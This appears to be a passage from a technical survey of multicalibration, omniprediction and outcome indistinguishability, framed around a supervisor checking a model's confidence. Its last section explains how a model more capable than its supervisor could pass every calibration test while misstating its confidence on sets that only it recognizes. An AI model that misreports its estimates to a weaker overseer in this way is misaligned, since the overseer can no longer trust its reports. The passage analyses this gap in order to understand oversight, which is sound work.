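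The way a supervisor measures confidence can also cause miscalibration on a group that nobody thought to list. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. This works poorly when a question has several right answers, because a model that can produce all of them may give a different one each time. In an example from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), this variation lowers the confidence to 0.3 although the accuracy is unchanged. The paper provides 12,000 questions in six factual domains, and each question has one, two, four or six right answers. It doesn't test multicalibration. A supervisor who grouped questions only by topic could miss this problem, but one who could recognize questions with several right answers could add them to the test class as a group.

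### When ordinary training is enough

Setting cases aside for a multicalibration repair leaves fewer for training the model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether the repair is worth the lost training data. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, with models ranging from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the unrepaired models on the cases that the repair would have used.

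The researchers chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, defined mostly by attributes such as race, gender and age, and by combinations such as "Black women". They measured the largest calibration error over these same groups, so the results don't show how large the error is for other groups.

On the tabular datasets, the repair did not improve simple neural networks, whose largest group error was already low after ordinary training. It could help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large image and language models. It worked best on the image and text datasets, where data were plentiful. The algorithms were very sensitive to settings such as the bin width and the tolerance, and avoiding overfitting could require trying many combinations. In a similar case from Futami and Ishida's experiments with weak labels, the repair left every measured error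 of an image model unchanged, even with full labels.

Hansen and colleagues also found that traditional calibration sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration, with much less computation and no settings to choose. They tried Platt scaling, which is similar to linear scaling, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. Neither is guaranteed to help. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) tested both on a US census task about laptop computers. Isotonic regression lowered the measured multicalibration error from about 0.05 to 0.03, but Platt scaling raised it to about 0.4. The overall calibration error rose just as sharply, so Platt scaling evidently fitted the whole population badly.

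As in the repair procedure, correcting an average gap of g on a share m of the cases lowers the squared error by m·g². This helps explain why training alone can be enough. Suppose a network can represent any such correction and, after training, no correction would lower the squared error by more than 0.0005. Then the gap on any set with 5% of the cases is at most 0.1, because 0.05 × 0.1² is 0.0005. The gap on a set with 0.05% of the cases could still be as large as 1, so training limits the gap much more tightly on large groups than on small ones.

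*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) turns this connection into a theorem. Hansen and colleagues note that the proof assumes an idealized training procedure. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, the proof also doesn't identify the groups for which a given network is calibrated. So a supervisor still has to measure the error on the groups that matter. Hansen and colleagues' experiments are also weak evidence about current language models, which are thousands of times larger than the largest models they tested.

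A supervisor who repairs a model has to apply the repair to new cases too. The 2018 pseudocode changes the predictions for the cases at hand but doesn't output the changes it made. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) therefore saves each update as a rule and applies the rules, in order, to new cases. It also requires calibration on each whole group, because searching for a fraction α to exempt would take too long.

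### Boosting with the prediction as an input

Gradient boosting, a standard method, builds a predictor as a sum of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The multicalibration version runs gradient boosting, adds its prediction to each case as a feature, and runs gradient boosting again. Trees in the new run can split on the prediction as well as on the other features, so they can isolate a set such as "legal answers with a confidence above 0.65". Nobody has to list the groups, though the features and the depth of the trees limit which groups the method can find.

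*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* proves that the final predictor is multiaccurate if the trees can add a constant to the predictions for any group in the class. If the trees can also limit that addition to group members whose predictions fall in a given range, the final predictor is multicalibrated after its predictions are rounded. Trees this flexible need more data to fit, so the method doesn't necessarily need less data overall than standard methods that round at every step.

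Each run changes the predictions, and therefore changes the sets that the next run can isolate, so it isn't obvious that the process settles down. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* proves that it does, at least on the training data. Let b_i be 1 if case i is in a set that the trees can isolate using the current predictions f, and 0 otherwise. Let h_i be the correction that the next run finds. If that run minimizes the squared error exactly, no average error remains on the set after the correction, so

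$$\frac1n\sum_i b_i\,(y_i-f_i)=\frac1n\sum_i b_i\,h_i .$$

The left side is the current predictor's multicalibration error on the set. If the next correction is small, this error is small too. As in the original repair procedure, the corrections can't all stay large, because each one lowers the training error. Over T runs, the smallest correction is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many runs.

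Error is harder to limit on new cases. For logarithmic loss, the paper also bounds the error on the whole population by about (p/n)^(1/6), ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of cases and p is the number of basic rules that the trees combine. Reaching this bound takes about (n/p)^(1/3) runs. With a million cases per rule, that is about 100 runs for a bound of about 0.1, and halving the bound takes 64 times as many cases. The bound requires rules that change smoothly with the prediction, so it doesn't cover ordinary decision trees.

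The researchers used five public datasets and up to 20 runs. They measured the error on 100 random trees from a broader class than the one used for training. Training error fell steadily, but held-out error reached a minimum and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. With the standard updates, the minimum came within two runs on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and after about six runs on the two with more than 20,000. A supervisor who uses this method should therefore stop when the held-out error stops falling.

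According to the same paper, whose authors mostly work at Meta, MCGrad runs in production "at web scale". But the paper's measurements come from the public datasets, so they don't show how much MCGrad improved predictions in production.

### Groups taken from the model's own representations

*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) also finds groups that nobody listed, by clustering cases according to the model's internal representations of them, such as the last layer's activations in a language model. It fits one calibration curve to all cases and a separate curve to each cluster. A penalty keeps each cluster's curve close to the overall one unless the data clearly support a difference, which reduces overfitting in small clusters.

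A new case can belong partly to several clusters. Suppose an answer about medical malpractice has a confidence of 0.7 and belongs 60% to a medical cluster, whose curve raises 0.7 to 0.9, and 40% to a legal cluster, whose curve lowers it to 0.5. Its corrected confidence is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

On six tabular datasets and several image and text datasets, the method matched or improved on strong methods that apply one correction to all cases. The gains were largest and most consistent on tabular data. Lavi and colleagues judge the results mainly by logarithmic loss and the Brier score, because they show that expected calibration error over all cases can be lower for the worse predictor. In the medical and legal example, the repair improves the Brier score, but the overall calibration error is zero both before and after it.

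Neither score measures the predictor's calibration on groups outside the clusters, and Lavi and colleagues don't claim that it is multicalibrated. The method can find only differences the model already represents internally. It also needs access to the model's activations, which a supervisor who can only submit questions doesn't have.

### Cases that algorithms can't tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use multicalibration to find where human judgment might reveal errors that a whole class of algorithms misses. They divide the cases into subsets within which no algorithm's predictions in that class correlate more than slightly with the outcome. If a physician's judgment still correlates with the outcome inside such a subset, it contains information that the algorithms don't provide.

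They applied this to atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung. The class contained eight leading algorithms from a public competition, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. For each of the 500 X-rays in the test set, the majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct diagnosis. Three other radiologists competed with the algorithms, and the two groups did about equally well across the full test set.

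Every algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung in all 148 patients in one subset, 29.6% of the total. The algorithms therefore couldn't tell these patients apart, but the radiologists partly could. Alur and colleagues report the radiologists' success as percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

| | Diseased patients identified (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
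|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this subset, but that conclusion depends on the measure. They use a correlation coefficient, which is zero for an algorithm that gives everyone the same diagnosis. Two of the radiologists each diagnosed one more patient correctly than the algorithms did, and the third diagnosed nine fewer. A hospital that replaced the algorithms with a radiologist for these patients would gain almost nothing in accuracy and would miss some collapsed lungs.

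The radiologists' judgments are more useful for adjusting probabilities. Of the 148 patients, 72% had a collapsed lung. Among the 35 whom radiologist 1 cleared, 17 had one, or 49%, compared with 79% of the other 113. Using these two probabilities instead of 0.72 for everyone lowers the Brier score on the subset from 0.203 to 0.187. Alur and colleagues prove a general version of this. Within each subset, a linear function of the expert's judgment has a squared error lower than that of any algorithm in the class by at least

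$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y)^2-2\alpha ,$$

where ŷ is the expert's judgment, the covariance is taken within the subset, and α is the largest covariance that the subset allows between an algorithm and the outcome. For radiologist 1, the first term is about 0.012.

The algorithms' predictions determined the subset, so nobody picked these patients because radiologists did well on them. Both the radiologists and the algorithms saw only the X-rays. But because other radiologists supplied the correct diagnoses, shared habits of reading X-rays could have favored the radiologists. The experiment also used the algorithms' yes-or-no diagnoses, and finer scores from the same algorithms might have distinguished some of the patients. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions tested, and there was too little data to tell for the remaining two.

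A second experiment used a much larger class of algorithms. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Alur and colleagues used 33 features of each photograph to build a predictor that was approximately multicalibrated for all decision trees of depth at most five. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. The human guesses still correlated with success among photographs to which the predictor gave similar probabilities.

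The participants saw the whole photograph, so their advantage may have come from details that the 33 features left out. Their guesses were still a test outside the chosen class, and the predictor failed it. A supervisor can likewise add "answers I doubt" to the test class and check whether the model is overconfident on those answers, even if the supervisor is right less often than the model.

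## What a supervisor may conclude from a pass

A supervisor usually checks a model's confidence to act on it, for example by accepting an answer or sending it to an expert. If the predictions pass, acting on them is nearly as good as following any rule in the test class. With slightly different tests, the supervisor can also work out in advance how much loss the decisions will cause. Both guarantees are relative to the test class and to the population the test cases came from.

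### One predictor for many decisions

Suppose that an accepted wrong answer takes 10 hours to fix later, and that a review always catches an error and takes the same time whether the answer is right or wrong. Two offices use the 1,000 medical and legal answers. A review takes the quick office 2 hours and the slow office 6. If each office decides which answers to review by topic alone, it has four possible rules.

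| Rule | Quick office, hours | Slow office, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Review everything | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Accept medical, review legal | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Accept legal, review medical | 3,500 | 5,500 |

The offices have different best rules, but both can find them from the repaired predictions of 0.9 for medicine and 0.5 for law. Accepting an answer that is right with probability v loses 10(1 − v) hours on average. The quick office should accept answers with predictions above 0.8, so only the medical ones, and the slow office should accept those above 0.4, so all of them. With the original confidence of 0.7, the quick office would review everything and waste 500 hours.

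Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, gave a name to predictors that serve many purposes in this way. A loss function ℓ(y, t) gives the cost of action t when the outcome is y. Let k_ℓ(v) be the action with the lowest expected loss when the outcome is 1 with probability v. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for a set of losses and a class C of rules, with tolerance ε, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_i,k_\ell(f_i))\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_i,c(i))\big]+\varepsilon$$

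for every loss ℓ in the set and every rule c in C. In words, no rule in C, judged on the distribution the cases come from, would have an average loss lower by more than ε.

The predictor doesn't depend on the loss, which is useful when nobody knows the loss at training time. A prediction that someone has an infectious disease may help decide whether they take a walk outdoors or work in a nursing home, and a future treatment may have risks that nobody knows yet. A classifier trained for one loss may be of little use for another. In an example from *Omnipredictors*, the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂) for two measurements x₁ and x₂. The probability exceeds 0.8 when x₁ > 4x₂ and exceeds 0.5 when x₁ > x₂. These boundaries are different lines, so a linear score that suits one threshold ranks some cases in the wrong order for the other, and recalibrating the score doesn't fix the ranking.

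Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration is enough when the losses are convex and don't change too fast with the action. Their proof takes one level set at a time. Suppose a rule accepts some of the answers in a level set and reviews the rest. If the predictor is multicalibrated for that rule, right answers are about as common among those the rule accepts as among those it reviews. The rule then does no better than choosing at random, and treating all the answers in the level set alike would do at least as well. The best single action depends only on the fraction that are right, and the predictor's user already takes that action. When actions lie on a scale, such as doses of a drug, the proof replaces the rule's actions in each level set with their average, which doesn't raise the loss because the loss is convex.

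The resulting tolerance is 2αB, where α bounds the covariance between a rule's action and the outcome within a level set, averaged over the level sets, and B is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the action. The original predictions have one level set, on which the rule "accept medical" has a covariance with correctness of 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.1. For the quick office, B is 0.8 if we count an accepted wrong answer as a loss of 1. The theorem therefore allows a shortfall of up to 0.16, or 1.6 hours per answer, and the actual shortfall is half an hour. After the repair, the covariance is zero, and no rule that uses only the topic would save either office any time on this mixture of answers.

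The guarantee extends to rules that add up weighted features, with a tolerance that grows in proportion to the total weight, but not to rules that compare a score with a cut-off. Suppose the test class contains only a length score of 1, 2 or 3, and that short, medium and long answers are equally common and right 40%, 90% and 40% of the time. Right and wrong answers then have the same average length score, so a predictor that gives every answer a 0.57 probability of being right passes. An office whose reviews take 4 hours each would use this predictor to review everything, although accepting all medium and long answers and reviewing only the short ones would take about 3.7 hours per answer. A supervisor can avoid this by adding "at least medium length" to the test class as a group.

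### Estimating the cost beforehand

Before anyone has graded the new answers, an office can estimate a rule's expected loss by treating the predictions as true and averaging the loss over modelled outcomes. With the original confidence of 0.7, the quick office would expect 150 of the 500 medical answers to be wrong. It would therefore estimate that accepting the medical answers and reviewing the legal ones takes 2,500 hours, compared with 2,000 for reviewing everything. The office would conclude that sorting by topic wastes 500 hours, when it actually saves 500.

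Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a property that rules out such mistakes. For each loss ℓ and rule c, they define a distinguisher that measures how much worse the rule does than the action the predictor recommends:

$$u_{\ell,c}(i,y)=\ell(y,c(i))-\ell(y,k_\ell(f_i)).$$

A predictor satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability (loss OI) if, for every such u, the averages on real and modelled outcomes differ by at most ε. In the example, the average is half an hour on modelled outcomes and minus half an hour on real ones. The gap is one hour per answer, or 0.1 if an accepted wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

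Loss OI implies omniprediction. If outcomes were drawn from the predictor's probabilities, no rule could beat the actions the predictor recommends, so u averages at least 0 on modelled outcomes. By loss OI, u therefore averages at least −ε on real outcomes. So on real outcomes from the same population, no rule in C beats the recommended actions by more than ε on average.

Loss OI concerns only the difference between two losses. To know each loss, a supervisor needs two further properties. Decision OI requires that the estimated loss of the predictor's recommended actions be accurate, and hypothesis OI requires the same for every rule in the class. Gopalan and colleagues show that these two properties together imply loss OI, with a tolerance equal to the sum of their tolerances.

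The accept-or-review example shows which tests they require. The outcome affects the cost only if the office accepts the answer. Let c_i be 1 for the answers a rule accepts and 0 for the rest. In units of an accepted wrong answer, the rule's actual cost minus its estimated cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_i\,(f_i-p^*_i)\big].$$

The estimate for a rule is right if the predictor is accurate on average over the answers that rule accepts. Multiaccuracy guarantees this for every rule in the class. The predictor's own recommendation is to accept everything above a threshold, and the estimate for that policy is right if the errors above the threshold average to zero, which follows from calibration. Overall calibration and multiaccuracy on the class together are called calibrated multiaccuracy, which is weaker than multicalibration. When every rule is yes-or-no, calibrated multiaccuracy gives loss OI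 for any bounded loss, convex or not. The earlier result in *Omnipredictors* required multicalibration and convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends omniprediction to losses that depend on the case, for example when wrong medical answers take longer to correct than wrong legal ones.

Rules with a numerical output t can require more tests. For squared error, the loss at outcome 1 minus the loss at outcome 0 is 1 − 2t, so multiaccuracy on t is enough. For the fourth power of the error, the difference also contains t² and t³, which the test class may not include. Gopalan and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated predictor that fails loss OI for a fourth-power loss at any tolerance below 4/9. This predictor is still an omnipredictor for that loss, so its decisions are as good as those of any rule in the class, but the estimated comparisons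 can be badly wrong.

Calibrated multiaccuracy also takes less computation than multicalibration. The algorithm alternates between correcting a group's average and recalibrating the whole predictor, and both steps lower the squared error. If the weak learner returns hypotheses with a correlation of 0.1, the best known bound is on the order of 100 calls, compared with a million for multicalibration with α = 0.1. It can also need fewer labelled cases, since Noarov and Roth obtain deterministic omnipredictors from about ε⁻² cases, against ε⁻³ for multicalibration.

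### Good decisions from wrong averages

The known constructions of omnipredictors mostly relied on multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy, which raised the question of whether every omnipredictor has some such property. In October 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues showed in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor's average prediction doesn't even have to match the average outcome.

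In one example, a case is a string of at least two random bits, and its outcome is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Each rule in the class uses a single bit, which gives no information about the outcome. The constant prediction 1/2 is therefore multicalibrated and an omnipredictor. A second predictor assigns 1 to every case whose outcome is 1, and 1/2 to the others. Its average prediction is 3/4, while the average outcome is 1/2, but it is still an omnipredictor.

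This is because moving a prediction towards p* never leads to a worse decision. Suppose an office accepts answers above a threshold. If a prediction crosses the threshold on its way to p*, then p* is on the far side too, so the new decision is better. If it doesn't cross, the decision stays the same. Casacuberta and colleagues prove this for every loss. They also show that whenever some yes-or-no outcome is nearly uncorrelated with every rule in a class, some omnipredictor for convex losses of the kind above has an average that is off by at least 1/4.

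Suppose 1,000 answers follow this pattern, with 500 right answers marked 1 and 500 wrong ones marked 1/2. A model that can count the bits could produce these predictions, but no rule in the supervisor's class could. The quick office accepts the answers marked 1 and reviews the rest, which takes 1,000 hours, half as long as the best rule in the class. The slow office accepts everything, which takes 5,000 hours. No rule in the class would do better, but the office would have planned for 2,500 hours, because the predictions suggest that only 250 answers are wrong.

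Loss OI doesn't allow this. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss OI is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy under two mild conditions. The loss must have a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome, and the class must include every rule that always takes the same action. In the example, review is a neutral action and "review everything" is one of the rules.

The proof compares the predictor's recommendations with the neutral action of reviewing everything, which has the same loss on real and modelled outcomes. If loss OI holds with tolerance ε, the estimated difference between the two losses is right to within ε, so the estimated loss of the recommended actions is also right to within ε. The estimate for any other rule is then right to within 2ε. These two guarantees are decision OI and hypothesis OI, which amount to calibration and multiaccuracy, respectively,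 on the tests that the loss generates. For a single review time, the calibration test covers only the total error above one threshold. A supervisor who wants good estimates for any review time needs the test at every threshold. Subtracting the results at two thresholds then bounds the total error between them by 2ε.

### Which property to demand

Omniprediction is enough for an office that only wants good decisions. If the office knows its review time, it can test the decisions directly by comparing their loss on graded answers with the loss of each rule. A predictor can fail a calibration test and still lead to good decisions, as the one with an average of 3/4 does. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms that go through loss OI may do unnecessary work for this purpose.

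An office that also has to plan its staffing should demand calibrated multiaccuracy. It is also a sensible default when several offices will use the predictions, because the supervisor can run the tests for yes-or-no rules without knowing any office's costs. Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for squared error too, although Gopalan and colleagues had earlier derived a similar guarantee from degree-2 multicalibration.

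Multicalibration is worth the extra work when someone might use group membership together with the stated confidence. Suppose each cell of this table contains 250 answers.

| Fraction right | Stated confidence 0.7 | Stated confidence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Legal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At each confidence level, the overall fraction of correct answers equals the confidence, and in each topic the average prediction and the fraction correct are both 0.5. The predictor therefore satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, and no rule that uses only the topic would beat its recommendations. The quick office reviews everything, which takes 2,000 hours. If it instead accepted the medical answers marked 0.7, of which only 25 are wrong, the total would be 1,750 hours.

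Multicalibration would have exposed this error. It supports a stronger guarantee, called swap omniprediction. Even using a different rule from the class for each stated confidence would not do better by more than ε on the same distribution. Casacuberta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that swap omniprediction and multicalibration are equivalent, apart from the sizes of the tolerances.

### When the mix of cases changes

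A law firm that adopts the model will ask it a different mix of questions from the one in the test record. Suppose p* stays the same for each case and only the frequencies change. Let w_i be the frequency of case i in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[f_i-p^*_i\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w_i\,(f_i-p^*_i)\big].$$

The right side is a multiaccuracy test on the old cases, with w in place of a group. If w is in the test class, the predictor's average is still right in the new mix. If w is a weighted sum of groups in the class, the average is still right, but within a larger tolerance. By a lemma of Gopalan and colleagues, the tolerance is multiplied by at most the sum of the absolute values of those weights.

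Suppose the share of legal answers rises from 50% to 80%. The weights are 0.4 on medical answers and 1.6 on legal ones, which total 2. If the test on each topic has an error of at most 0.005, the average prediction in the new mix is off by at most 0.01. The repaired predictions average 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, which matches the 58% of new answers that are right. The original confidence of 0.7 would be off by 0.12.

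Suppose the topics stay at half each, but more of the legal answers cite overruled cases, which the supervisor can't recognize. In the old mix, 100 of the 500 legal answers cited such cases and 10 of those were right, while 240 of the other 400 were right. In the new mix, half of the legal answers cite overruled cases, so only 35% are right, but the predictor still gives them 0.5. The weight is 2.5 on legal answers that cite overruled cases and 0.625 on the other legal answers, and no combination of "medical" and "legal" can reproduce it. The slow office accepts the legal answers and loses an average of 6.5 hours on each, although the rule "review legal", which is in its class, would take 6. The supervisor can't detect the change by counting topics, because their shares are the same.

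Even when w is in the class, a correct average doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the table with four cells, suppose all the new answers are legal, with half marked 0.7 and half marked 0.3. The average prediction is still right, but half of the answers at each level are wrong. Of every 1,000 answers, the slow office accepts 500 and reviews 500, which takes 5,500 hours, while accepting everything would take 5,000. The original calibration check covered only the old mix of answers. Decisions carry over safely if the predictor is calibrated on the reweighted cases, and multicalibration ensures this when the weights come from groups in the class.

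Gopalan and colleagues prove a version of this in *Omnipredictors* for a supervisor who moves from the whole population to one group. The test class must contain every combination of the group with a rule. For example, if decision trees of depth 2 define the groups and trees of depth 3 are the rules, trees of depth 5 are enough. For yes-or-no rules, no rule in the class would then do better on the group's cases by more than 4αB divided by the group's share of the old population. With α = 0.001 and B = 0.8, this bound is 0.064 for a group with 5% of the cases, compared with 0.0016 for the whole population. The supervisor may also use a different loss in each group, which would suit a treatment that affects age groups differently.

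Reweighting can't represent a change in p* itself. If a court overrules a case, an answer that relies on it may go from right to wrong even though its text and the model's confidence stay the same. The supervisor would need new outcomes to detect the change.

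## What a pass leaves unchecked

A pass shows how a model does only on the groups in the test class. A model stronger than the supervisor may recognize other sets of cases, and it can still pass if it misstates its confidence only on those. Four of the five steps in this argument can be proved, and the other is an assumption about models.

1. A pass limits the error only on groups in the test class, and only to within the tolerance. This is true by definition. In the formulation of *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a multicalibration test receives three things about a case: whether it belongs to the group, the stated probability and the outcome. Nothing else about the case can affect the result.
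2. A predictor can pass every test and still be far from the true probabilities on a set outside the class. The ten-feature example below proves this for one class of tests.
3. A model that is stronger than its supervisor can recognize some of these sets. This is the assumption about models.
4. A model that recognizes such a set can state the same confidence there as a model that doesn't. The supervisor's tests then give both models the same result, because they compare only stated probabilities with outcomes. (Supervisors who can query the model or read its code can run more tests, but their class still has limits.)
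5. A pass therefore doesn't show that a model reports its best estimate.

The assumption in step 3 is plausible whenever a model is more capable than whoever checks it, and theory gives it some indirect support. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* proves that a predictor can't, in general, require less computation than the tests it passes. A supervisor with demanding tests may therefore be checking a model with more computing power than any of those tests. But a model with enough power to recognize a set may still not recognize it. The five steps also don't imply that a model will misreport, which depends on its training.

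### A pattern across ten features

Suppose each answer's record has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the answer is long or cites a statute. Each feature is "yes" for half of the answers, independently of the others. An answer has a 0.9 chance of being right if an odd number of its features are "yes", and a 0.5 chance otherwise. The model assigns every answer a 0.7 chance of being right.

The supervisor tests every group defined by fixing at most four features, such as "long and cites no statute". There are 4,521 of these groups, including the whole population, and the average true probability is exactly 0.7 in each. The supervisor finds no error, even though every prediction is off by 0.2.

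This is because each of these groups leaves at least one feature free. A free feature is "yes" half the time, and switching it changes whether the number of "yes" features is odd or even. So half of the answers in the group have an odd number of them, and the average true probability is (0.9 + 0.5)/2, or 0.7.

| Features fixed | Number of groups | Share of answers in each group | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
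| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 180 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 960 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | 53,504 | 1/32 to 1/512 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 0.2 |

The supervisor could test every group defined by up to nine features, 58,025 tests in all, and still find no error. Groups that fix all ten features do reveal the error, but each contains only about one answer in a thousand. Averaged over the whole population, the error on such a group is about 0.0002, well within most tolerances.

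The pattern is simple, though, and the tests miss it because none of them counts the "yes" features. A supervisor who thought to count them would soon see it. About a quarter of all answers have exactly five, and 90% of those are right, so a hundred such answers would be enough to show that 0.7 is wrong.

As in the medical and legal example, this record could have come from a model that has not learned the pattern or from one that has learned it but states 0.7 anyway. In that example, the supervisor could at least see that 0.7 was wrong. Here, both models pass unless the supervisor adds a test that counts, in which case both fail.

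An error that no available test can detect can still waste time, even though no rule in the test class would lead to better decisions. Suppose an office needs 4 hours to review an answer and 10 hours to fix a wrong one it has accepted. The model assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7, but half the answers have a 0.9 chance of being right and the other half have a 0.5 chance. The office accepts them all and spends an average of 3 hours per answer on fixes. If the model assigned 0.9 and 0.5 instead, the office would accept the first group and review the second, spending an average of 2.5 hours per answer. A competitor who had noticed the pattern would save the same half hour per answer on average.

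### Why the gap is general

The ten-feature example is artificial, but a multicalibrated predictor leaves a similar gap whenever its confidence is well away from 0 and 1. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) proves this by connecting multicalibration to an older result about problems that are hard to compute.

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to 1,000 answers, each either right or wrong, and is perfectly calibrated at this level on every group in the test class. Then 700 of the answers are right. A group that contains 200 of the 1,000 has 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which is 20% of all the right answers and 20% of all the wrong ones. Every group in the class likewise contains the same share of the right answers as of the wrong ones, so knowing that an answer belongs to a group doesn't help anyone guess whether it is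 right. The supervisor's tests can't distinguish the outcomes from tosses of a coin that comes up "right" 70% of the time.

If we combine all 300 wrong answers with a random 300 of the right ones, any rule in the class will classify these 600 answers as right or wrong with only about 50% accuracy. Complexity theorists call this a hardcore set. In general, a level set with confidence v contains a hardcore set that makes up a share 2·min(v, 1 − v) of its answers, which is 60% at a confidence of 0.7, 10% at 0.95 and 100% at 0.5.

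With approximate calibration, a rule may do somewhat better than chance. If each group's error at this level is at most ε, measured against the whole level set, then a rule in the class guesses correctly on at most a fraction

$$\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2v(1-v)}$$

of the hardcore set. For ε = 0.01 this is about 52% at a confidence of 0.7 and 61% at 0.95. At 0.99 the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also exempts level sets that contain too few cases.

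In 1995, Impagliazzo proved the original hardcore lemma under the assumption that every simple procedure gets the outcome wrong on at least a fraction δ of cases. Casacuberta and colleagues don't need this assumption, because they find a hardcore set inside each large enough level set of any multicalibrated predictor. With the assumption, these hardcore sets together make up at least a fraction 2δ of all cases. One simple procedure is to guess "right" whenever the stated confidence is above 1/2. It is wrong on a share min(v, 1 − v) of each level set, and by assumption these shares average at least δ, which gives the bound. A supervisor therefore can't shrink the hidden part below 2δ by repairing the predictor with simple tests.

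*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) measures the same thing by how much noise it takes to hide the outcomes. Suppose the grades of the 1,000 answers must be altered until they look like fair coin tosses to every test in the class. The 600 answers in the hardcore set already look that way. The other 400 are all right, so replacing their grades with coin tosses is enough, and this changes about 200 grades, or 20% of the total. If tests in the class could identify which answers are right, 50% of the grades would have to change. The difference, 30%, is the error rate of the best rule in the class, which here is to call every answer right. The paper proves a general version of this relationship. It also uses multicalibration to construct a single way of adding noise that works for many measures of hardness at once.

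A stronger model can run tests that the supervisor can't. If the 1,000 answers are long sums, for example, a model that can do the arithmetic can identify the 700 right ones. It could give those a probability of 1 and the rest 0, but it would pass the supervisor's tests equally well by giving every answer 0.7. Dwork and colleagues call such a predictor "an incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". They contrast this with pseudorandomness, which usually aims to make a simple deterministic object look random. Here, a simple random model replaces what may be complicated deterministic laws.

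### Four ways a set can escape the tests

Some sets are too complex for the supervisor to find, even when the record contains all the information needed. With ten features, the supervisor could test all 1,023 rules of the form "an odd number of these features are 'yes'". With 1,000 features there are about 10³⁰¹ such rules, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the right one from outcomes that are partly random. Similarly, a reader can miss a subtle mistake in a long program even though every line is there to read.

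Other sets are too small for their errors to exceed the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model can be completely certain and wrong on 1% of all cases, or 10,000 in a million, and still pass, even if the supervisor has a test for exactly that group.

Errors on small groups can also add up. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* constructs a predictor that is calibrated overall and passes the test for each group, but is badly wrong on half of the population. Suppose a model uses 100 equally common confidence levels, from 0.01 to 1. At each level, the fraction of answers that are right equals the confidence, and the test class includes a group containing exactly those right answers. At a confidence of 0.5, this group holds 0.5% of all answers. The confidence is off by 0.5 within the group, since every answer there is right, but the error measured against the whole population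 is only 0.0025. None of the 100 tests finds a larger error. Yet together the groups contain every right answer, about half of all answers, and the confidence on them is off by 1/3 on average.

The paper's remedy is a stricter standard called strict multicalibration. At each level of confidence, the supervisor finds the largest discrepancy that any test shows, then averages these discrepancies over all levels. In this example the average is about 1/3, so the predictor fails.

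Some sets depend on facts that nobody recorded. A record can identify every person and still omit facts that affect the outcome. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether they can repay a loan. Even a predictor that is exactly right given the record can therefore look wrong to someone who knows more.

A hospital study suggests that this happens in practice. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examined patients who came to an emergency room with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine recorded facts to help decide whom to admit. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose nine facts were identical. Any algorithm that uses only these facts must give everyone in a group the same risk. But within a group, physicians were still more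 likely to admit the patients who later had serious problems, so they must have used other information, perhaps what they saw when they examined the patient.

Alur and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because most of the 669 groups contain only a few patients. The pattern was clearer when they grouped patients by risk score. But that comparison is weaker evidence, because a physician could beat the score just by making better use of the same nine facts.

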